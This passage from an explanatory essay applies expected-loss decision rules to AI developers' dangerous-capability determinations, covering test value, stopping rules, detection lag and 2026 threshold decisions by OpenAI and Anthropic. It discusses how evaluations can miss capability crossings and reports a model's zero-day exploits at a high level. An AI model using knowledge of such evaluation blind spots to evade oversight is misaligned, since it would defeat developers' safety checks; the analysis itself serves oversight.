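In the worked example, the crossing probability is 21.1% and L is 10. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.79 from declaring now and 2.11 from not declaring. Suppose a further test gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the model is above or below the threshold.

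| Test result | Probability of this result | Crossing probability afterwards | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | 26.9% | 70.6% | Declare |
| Below | 73.1% | 2.9% | Do not declare |

The developer then errs only when the test does, so its expected loss is

0.789 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.211 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.29

The value of information is the reduction in expected loss, here 0.79 − 0.29 = 0.50 false-alarm costs, or $25 million using the invented figures. The developer should buy the test if the test and the delay together cost less than that. Even a perfect test would be worth only $39.5 million, because the developer can limit its expected loss to that amount by declaring now.

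New data are valuable only if they might change the decision, as Vervaart explains in *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* (2024), a tutorial on drug trials. The developer in the example would declare on its present evidence, so a test is useless unless a negative result could bring the crossing probability below 9.1%. To do this, the test must be right at least 73% of the time, so one that is right 70% of the time is worthless. If the loss ratio L is 100, the cutoff falls to 0.99%. A negative result from the 90% test would still leave a crossing probability of 2.9%, so the developer should declare without running it.

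Repeating the same kind of test is worth less, because it leaves the elicitation shortfall as uncertain as before. In the example, even an unlimited number of similar questions would be worth about $14 million, less than a single 90% test whose errors are unrelated to the first test's.

A test result is also of little use if the developer can't act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a firm that received evaluation findings every fortnight but changed its production system only three times in five months. This suggests that the firm was slower at fixing problems than at finding them, although it may have bundled many fixes into each release. Similarly, a positive test result prevents little harm if the stronger safeguards won't be ready for months.

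*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) argues that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is. The $25 million, for example, is the test's value for one decision only. The same test might also show which safeguards the model needs, and the developer would have to count the value of that information separately.

### What waiting costs

If the model stays in use under its existing safeguards during the test, people remain exposed to the harm. In the example, a missed crossing costs $500 million a year, so with a 21.1% probability that the threshold has been crossed, each month of waiting has an expected cost of about $8.8 million. After 2.8 months, the total expected cost of waiting exceeds the $25 million the test is worth.

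A quick, rough test can therefore be better than a slow, precise one. In *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022) compared two hypothetical tests for toxic chemicals, one that took a year and a more precise one that took five. Ignoring delay, the slower test was worth $36.7 billion and the faster one $31.4 billion. Counting delay, the figures fell to $23.1 billion and $28.9 billion. The slower test was worth more when there was less uncertainty about the chemical's toxicity at the start. The regulator in these calculations left people exposed until it had clear evidence of danger, which made waiting especially harmful.

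The developer could instead hold the model back during the test. Vervaart draws a corresponding distinction for drugs, between approving a drug while research continues and allowing its use only within research. The second makes more sense when approval is hard to reverse, as publishing a model's weights would be. But holding back something useful also delays its benefits. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an illustration in which two more years of research on a treatment would save 435.5 years of good health through a better decision and lose 127.4 through the delay.

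### Temporary safeguards

Temporary safeguards can reduce the expected loss from waiting. They might include monitoring, limits on who may use the model, or a filter that blocks too much to keep permanently. Suppose they cost $2 million a month and prevent 80% of the harm that the full safeguards would prevent. As in the earlier estimate, the cost of safeguards counts only if the model doesn't need them. Excluding the cost of the test itself, a three-month test then compares with the other choices as follows.

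| Choice | Expected harm during the test | Expected cost of unneeded temporary safeguards | Expected loss from the final decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare now | – | – | $39.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Do not declare | – | – | $105.5 million | $105.5 million |
| Test without temporary safeguards | $26.4 million | – | $14.5 million | $40.9 million |
| Test with temporary safeguards | $5.3 million | $4.7 million | $14.5 million | $24.5 million |

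Testing for three months with temporary safeguards is $15 million better than declaring at once, while testing without them is slightly worse. The advantage depends on the developer running the test. If it kept the temporary safeguards for a year without testing, its expected loss would be about $40 million, no better than declaring at once. A developer that chooses to test with temporary safeguards should therefore set a date for the decision and commit to declaring if the test isn't finished by then.

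Companies already do something similar. Anthropic called its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 provisional, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in August 2026 while its evidence about Astra was still preliminary. An earlier Anthropic policy required interim measures when the full safeguards weren't ready, but only after the company had determined that the model needed the full safeguards.

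### When to stop testing

A developer that can test again after each result needs a rule for when to stop. In *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, Coleman traces this problem to the Second World War, when a US Navy captain complained that comparing two shells with a fixed number of firings was wasteful, because an experienced officer could often see the answer early. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald.

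In the Bayesian version of Wald's problem, the developer can accept either hypothesis, that the threshold has been crossed or that it hasn't, or pay for another test. The best rule sets two cutoffs for the probability that the threshold has been crossed. The developer declares a crossing if the probability is above the upper cutoff, does not declare one if it is below the lower cutoff, and tests again if it is in between. The more a test costs, the closer together the cutoffs are.

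Suppose the developer in the example can repeat the 90% test for $5 million each time, with independent errors and no harm while it waits. It should keep testing until positive results outnumber negative ones by two, or the reverse, which takes 2.4 tests on average. The probability that the threshold has been crossed is then 95.6% if positive results lead and 0.3% if negative results lead. In either case, the expected loss from deciding is at most $2.2 million, which is less than the price of another test. This plan has an expected cost of $14.0 million, including the tests, compared with $19.5 million for deciding after a single test. If each test cost $15 million, the developer should stop after one.

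The sequential probability ratio test needs no prior. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) proposed multiplying the likelihood ratios of successive results and stopping when the product reaches an upper or lower limit. For error rates of about 5% in each direction, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Suppose a model above the threshold solves 50% of certain tasks and one below it solves 30%. A test with a fixed number of tasks needs about 62 to achieve these error rates, while Wald's needs a little over 30 on average. A model that solves 40% would take about 50 tasks, because its results favour neither hypothesis. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for two simple hypotheses, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

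AISI's new tool, *optstop*, instead stops testing once the estimated success rate is precise enough, by default when a 97% interval is less than 5 percentage points wide (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine trial settings, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts, with scores that differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the tool treats the interval as five times wider so that it doesn't stop before a rare success can appear. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, which Pilditch checked separately.

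Precision is a sensible aim when reporting a score, but deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold may require more or less of it. If the threshold corresponds to a 25% success rate, an estimate of 70%, give or take 10 points, is precise enough to show that the model has crossed it. An estimate of 24%, give or take 2.5 points, is not precise enough to settle the question because the range includes the threshold.

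### Peeking at the results

A Bayesian developer may look at its results after every task, as long as it counts every attempt. The posterior depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the observed results, so 7 successes in 10 attempts lead to the same posterior whether the developer planned 10 attempts or stopped because it liked the score.

Statisticians call this optional stopping, and many distrust it because someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually reject a true hypothesis. The Bayesian defence, that posterior odds stay accurate whatever the stopping rule, depends on the prior. In *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, de Heide and Grünwald (2017) repeated a well-known simulation that drew the true values from the prior and continued testing until the odds reached 10 to 1 or there were 25 observations. The posterior odds remained accurate. But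 when they fixed the true effect at plausible values, the odds were much less accurate with optional stopping than with a fixed sample size. They conclude that the defence works for people who would bet on their priors, and that most people choose priors partly for convenience. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, also finds that Bayesian methods are immune to stopping rules only under specific conditions.

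In the worked example, a critic might fear that the developer will keep testing until the crossing probability drops below 9.1% and then decide not to declare. If the developer's prior and likelihood are right, this would clear at most 37% of the models that are really above the threshold, which may be too many for a regulator. To guarantee a limit of 5% however long testing lasts, the developer could clear a model only when the odds of a crossing have fallen to a twentieth of their starting value, which here means a crossing probability of 1.3%. This limit is an average over all models above the threshold, so the developer could wrongly clear those just above it more often.

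Newer methods offer stricter guarantees by using e-values, which work like the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at odds that are fair if it is true. If the hypothesis is true, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so rejecting the hypothesis at $20 keeps the error rate within 5% whenever the betting stops. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that Wald's test without its lower limit is a special case of this approach.

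*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to auditors who choose each new test based on earlier results. Some of the paper's audits reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. However, while finding a failure proves that a system isn't robust, passing a targeted audit proves that it is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure that exists. Developers have the same difficulty when they test for a dangerous ability and don't find it.

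### How a negative determination decays

A decision not to declare becomes less reliable as time passes. Developers update their models, and users find better prompts and tools even for a model that hasn't changed. Even if it has run no new tests, the developer should gradually raise its estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold.

The theory of quickest change detection deals with this kind of repeated decision. Its general aim, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains, is to detect a change as soon as possible while limiting false alarms. In the Bayesian version by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, which *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes, the loss is the probability of a false alarm plus a weight times the average delay. If the chance of a change is the same in every period, the best rule is to declare when the posterior probability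 that the change has happened reaches a cutoff. With a monthly chance h of crossing, the probability p rises between tests to

p + (1 − p) × h

After the negative result in the example, p is 2.9%. If h is 2%, p reaches the cutoff of 9.1% in a little over three months.

### How late tests detect a crossing

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modelled how far tests lag behind a model's true abilities. They assume that all dangers lie on one scale and that tests never report an ability the model lacks. The estimate of danger is the highest level that any test detects, so it can only be too low. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with a detection rate of k per level, the chance that they still miss a crossing when the model is x levels above the threshold is

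e^(−kx)

Once the model is well above the bottom of the scale, the estimate is about 1/k levels too low on average. In the simulations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and the model rises one level per period. The strong tests have four times the detection rate of the weak ones.

| Tests | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected (periods) |
|---|---|---|
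| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | 40% | 1.27 |

With weak tests, losing sensitivity above level 6 shortens the average detection lag only because many late detections become misses, which the average excludes. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had detected past crossings could therefore mistake less sensitive tests for better ones. If the threshold itself lies where testing is very weak, the chance of never detecting the crossing exceeds 80%.

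Bova and colleagues also find a trade-off in where to spend a limited testing budget. If a developer tests only near its models' current level, its estimates fall further behind as the models improve, but if it tests only near the threshold, it may not notice the models approaching the threshold. They recommend dividing the budget between the two levels, and warn that competition may reduce spending on tests just as models become more dangerous.

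The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues could not work out detection rates for real evaluations. Their model also leaves out false positives, so it can't show when more sensitive tests would produce too many of them. Later work, such as Zhou and colleagues', limits false positives, and change detection methods balance them against delay, but neither provides the missing detection rates.

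In the worked example, if the detection rate were 0.2 per index point, a model would be on average 5 points above the threshold when the tests detected it. At 12 points a year, the average delay would be five months. If the rate of progress doubled, the delay would halve to two and a half months, but the model would still be on average 5 points above the threshold when detected.

### Setting a re-test date

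A developer can set a re-test date by working out when its negative determination will no longer justify not declaring. If the latest estimate is m, its standard deviation is s and capability grows by g a month, the time left in months is

(T − m − c × s) / g

where T is the threshold and c is the margin in standard deviations for the chosen loss ratio, about 1.3 at L = 10. Suppose a later round of tests puts the model at 150 with a standard deviation of 4.5. With growth of 1 point a month, the determination lasts four months, and with growth of 2 points it lasts two. At L = 100, the margin is 10.5 points, more than the 10 points between the estimate and the threshold, so the developer should already have declared.

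Uncertainty about growth brings the date forward. If the annual growth of 12 points has a standard deviation of 6, the date moves from four months to three and a half. The developer must also allow time to test and decide. If that takes six weeks, testing should start after two months.

The same method works with time horizons. Suppose a threshold is set at four times a model's measured horizon, or two doublings away. Suppose also that the horizon estimate is about as uncertain as METR's improved estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. At L = 10, the margin takes up about 0.7 of a doubling. The determination then lasts about 168 days if horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated, and about 114 days under its more recent estimate of 89 days.

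Anthropic's original policy required new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months to catch other improvements. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post criticizing the 2024 revision, that revision extended the three months to six. Anthropic has since replaced the revised policy too. In the example, three months would be short enough and six months too long, although six months would be safe for a model 20 points below the threshold. A fixed interval is easy for outsiders to check, so a developer could keep one as a maximum and test sooner when its latest estimate or a sudden improvement in tools justifies it.

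## Two determinations of 2026 examined with the rule

In 2026 OpenAI determined that a model had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Anthropic determined that its threshold for AI-accelerated research had been met. Neither company published a crossing probability or a loss ratio. Outsiders can still use the break-even loss ratio to work out which combinations of probability and loss ratio would make each decision consistent with the rule.

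### Astra in August and September

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

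On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. It cited expert assessments and several days of internal tests, which showed large advances in cybersecurity and agentic coding, but it gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all agentic use of the model. It also said that government agencies and some AI safety organisations would test the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause doesn't count as a loss caused by the finding about Astra.

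On 1 September, OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and this time it described the evidence:

| Test | Result | Bearing on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, on writing exploits for known flaws | 100% | Weak, because the flaws were not new and Astra may have seen them in training |
| Internal version with 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently | Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days | Stronger, because of the zero-days |
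| Expert-led test on a hardened browser | Opening a web page let Astra run commands on the computer | Direct |
| Expert-led test on a hardened operating system | Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control | Direct |

The threshold requires success against "many" systems, but the two expert-led tests covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI therefore had to judge, without measuring it, that Astra could also succeed against other systems. That judgement seems reasonable, since browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software.

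According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger safeguards. At first, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. The safeguards give some idea of how a false alarm would have affected users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they may flag legitimate work as misuse, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. When a customer's own software is calling the model, a flagged task stops. OpenAI also bears the monitoring overhead of roughly 20%.

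### What acting in August implies

OpenAI acted on 7 August without claiming that a crossing was likely. The loss ratio that would justify this depends on how likely it thought a crossing was:

| Crossing probability on 7 August | Smallest L that justifies acting |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

These are only lower limits, because a company with L = 100 would also have acted at 30%.

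An upper limit on OpenAI's ratio, L, has to come from a case in which it did not act, such as GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI gave Sol a 5% chance of being at Critical, L was at most 19. If it acted on Astra at 10%, L was also at least 9. With probabilities of 1% for Sol and 30% for Astra, L could be anywhere from 2.3 to 99. Outsiders could therefore learn a good deal about OpenAI's values from two recorded probabilities, but only if the two models were far enough apart in time for a decision and close enough in probability to give a narrow range for L.

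The September decision is much less informative. If OpenAI was 90% sure by then, declaring was right for any L above 0.11, so even a company that cared nearly nine times as much about false alarms as about missed crossings would have declared. Getting to 90% required new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 if OpenAI started at 10%, or 21 if it started at 30%. Working zero-day exploits against hardened software could plausibly be that strong as evidence, since a model below the threshold would rarely produce them.

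The August step was also not a full declaration. OpenAI restricted the model, kept testing and left the formal finding until later, which resembles the option of testing under temporary safeguards. With the invented costs from the worked example, and leaving out the price of the test, the expected losses at a crossing probability of p are:

Declare now: $50 million × (1 − p)

Do not declare: $500 million × p

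Test for three months with temporary safeguards: $11 million + $64 million × p

Testing with temporary safeguards has the lowest expected loss when p is between 2.5% and 34%. A company with L = 10 should therefore have done roughly what OpenAI did, whether it put the probability at 10% or 30%. Real losses would shift the 2.5% and 34% limits, but the range is wide enough that a developer could choose this option with only a rough estimate of p.

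### Why September does not prove August right

Whether a decision was good depends on what the developer knew when it made it, so the September finding does not by itself show that OpenAI was right to act in August. In the foundry example, 2.4% of unflagged hooks are cracked. An inspector with L = 10 should keep them, and one who scrapped an unflagged hook and then found a crack in it would have been lucky. Similarly, if OpenAI had seen only a 1% chance of a crossing in August and had a loss ratio of 10, its precautions would have been a mistake under the rule, even though Astra turned out to be above the threshold.

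The September confirmation gives some information about how strong the August evidence was. Suppose an outsider thought it equally likely that the August evidence justified a 10% or a 30% probability of a crossing. A crossing is three times as probable in the second case, so after the September finding the outsider should put the chance that 30% was the right figure at 75%. This is a modest update from a single case, and it depends on OpenAI having made both findings correctly.

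A record of several such alarms would be more informative. A developer that takes precautions whenever the crossing probability reaches 10% should see many of its alarms prove false. If it always acted at 30%, the chance of five confirmed alarms in a row would be about 0.2%. A perfect record would suggest that the developer waits until it is nearly certain, which is much too late at L = 10. The public should therefore not treat an unconfirmed alarm as a failure, because a developer that expects to be mocked for one has a reason to wait too long.

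### "Observe or expect"

One way to cross Anthropic's threshold is to double the pace of AI progress, plausibly through automated research. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A continuation of the trend must also seem likely to bring even more acceleration.

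Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 81-fold. Anthropic warns that making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, because doubling research inputs may not double the output.

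Cotra estimates how much researchers' work must speed up for overall progress to become twice as fast. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. This takes the equivalent of four to nine times as much work if researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally. The requirement grows as researchers use up the easier ideas, so Cotra puts it at about ten times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The similar figures give some support for a doubling, but the support is weak because the assumptions would fit a wide range of answers and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

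### From "less than 2" to a declaration

Anthropic's case for being below the threshold had been in question for months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). According to Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), the company was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

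*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of the report with a central estimate closer to the threshold, just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. Both Zinner and Brinsa report that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than 2" was literally true of that number, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

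In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed on 5 November that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not.

On the same day, METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's internal capability index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI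 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The day after publication, Cotra took the published results to show that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned the other way, because they were judging where Anthropic stood in mid-July and Cotra had three more months of progress to consider.

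Anthropic made its determination in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. In the 2 November version, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It declared the threshold met in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this declaration "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it contrasted with what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the assessment is about a single model and the declaration is about where the company's research is heading.

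### A probability near one half

METR's intervals allow a rough calculation of the crossing probability. The calculations below assume that the logarithm of the acceleration is normally distributed, with a spread taken from the upper half of the interval for the index. They give only the probability that the acceleration is at least twofold.

| Reading of the evidence | Crossing probability | Break-even loss ratio |
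|---|---|---|
| METR's overall estimate of about 2 | 50% | 1 |
| The index estimate of 1.9 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Equal weight on the estimates of 1.9 and 1.4 | 22% | 3.5 |
| The index estimate, combined with a sceptical prior centred on 1.25 | 3.1% | 31 |

If the probability of a crossing is near one half, a developer should declare the threshold crossed when its loss ratio L is above about 1. A company with L = 10 should declare on any of the first three readings.

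The last row shows how much a prior can still matter. That prior's centre is plausible. Mowshowitz reports that one well-known researcher had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. Yet METR concluded that the speed-up was about 2 times. Either its researchers' priors were much wider than the one in the table, or they saw much stronger evidence than the index alone. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have only the index.

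The same arithmetic applies to the researchers' view of July. If most of them leaned towards "not crossed", they put the probability that the threshold had been crossed below 50%. Which way the majority leaned would decide the matter only for someone who considered the two errors equally bad. At 40%, the developer should still have declared if L was above 1.5, and at 30% if it was above 2.3.

Anthropic's decisions not to declare in August and to declare in November set an upper and a lower bound on its loss ratio. If it believed the probability of a crossing was 40% in August and 60% in November, its ratio was between 0.67 and 1.5, meaning it treated a missed crossing as about as bad as a false alarm. If it put the August probability at only 10%, its ratio could have been as high as 9, but 10% is hard to reconcile with a central estimate just below 2.

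A ratio near 1 could be reasonable here. METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, so declaring a few months late may have done little harm. A false alarm would also have done little harm. The measures that Anthropic plans at this threshold include keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development, ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment and externally reviewed progress reports. Most of these would be useful to a company somewhat below the threshold, and none requires it to stop training. When both errors do little harm, small changes in the estimates can change the ratio greatly, and estimating it would require the company's own figures.

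### Forecasts that outsiders cannot see

It makes sense to let an expectation count because benchmark scores show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that produced it. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A developer that waits for the scores will therefore tend to miss crossings, and the word "expect" lets it act sooner.

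But the word also changes what the developer has to estimate, and the policy doesn't limit how far ahead the developer may look. Suppose the best estimate of the current acceleration is 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The probability that it is at least 2 is 25%. If the developer expects the acceleration to reach 2.1 in six months, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the probability that it will be at least 2 then is 60%. At L = 1, the developer should declare if it looks six months ahead but not if it looks only at the present. At L = 10, it should declare either way. When the loss ratio is low, the decision therefore depends on the date chosen, and the developer could bring a declaration forward or delay it by changing only that date.

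In August, too, if an indicator stood at 1.97 and the acceleration was still growing, a doubling was probably not far off. Anthropic could defend its decision more easily on what it had observed than on what it should have expected, although its belief that the estimate was too high supports both defences.

Readers can check an observed acceleration against data, but they need to see the forecast to check an expected one. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them because they were redacted, along with estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers.

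That concern is legitimate, and full disclosure would not have produced agreement anyway. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But Anthropic could probably publish a forecast acceleration, with an interval and a date, without revealing how it trains its models. Outsiders could then apply their own loss ratios immediately and, because the forecast has a date, score it later.

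Without those figures, the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Brinsa adds that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. These are better reasons to want a second reviewer than to doubt METR.

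### Evidential standards instead of expected loss

Both companies could reply that they were asking whether the evidence met a standard, not trying to minimise expected loss. OpenAI took precautions when it could not rule out a crossing and made its formal finding when it believed one had occurred. Anthropic asked whether it observed or expected a doubling. On this view, the ratios calculated above do not describe how the companies made their decisions.

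The reply has some merit. A reviewer can judge whether evidence supports a conclusion without deciding how large a loss to assign to a catastrophe, as METR did when it found the February report's case inadequate. A standard fixed in advance also gives executives less room to adjust the losses when a launch is due. The implied ratios are inferred from the decision, so they don't show what anyone was thinking.

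Still, Rudner's argument applies here, because how strict a standard should be depends on the harm from each error. Courts require more certainty to convict than to award damages, because they regard a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful award. If "expect" means "consider more likely than not", Anthropic's wording sets the cutoff at 50%, which implies that the two errors are equally harmful. Anthropic may not have intended that, and could correct it by stating a lower probability.

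OpenAI's two standards fit the expected-loss rule well. OpenAI required less evidence for restrictions it could lift within weeks than for a formal finding with longer-lasting consequences, and under the rule, less evidence is needed when a false alarm would do less harm. Anthropic has only one standard for this threshold, and meeting it triggers measures ranging from better record-keeping to the company's most ambitious security projects. Its policy notes, however, that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, which would call for less demanding versions of the same measures.
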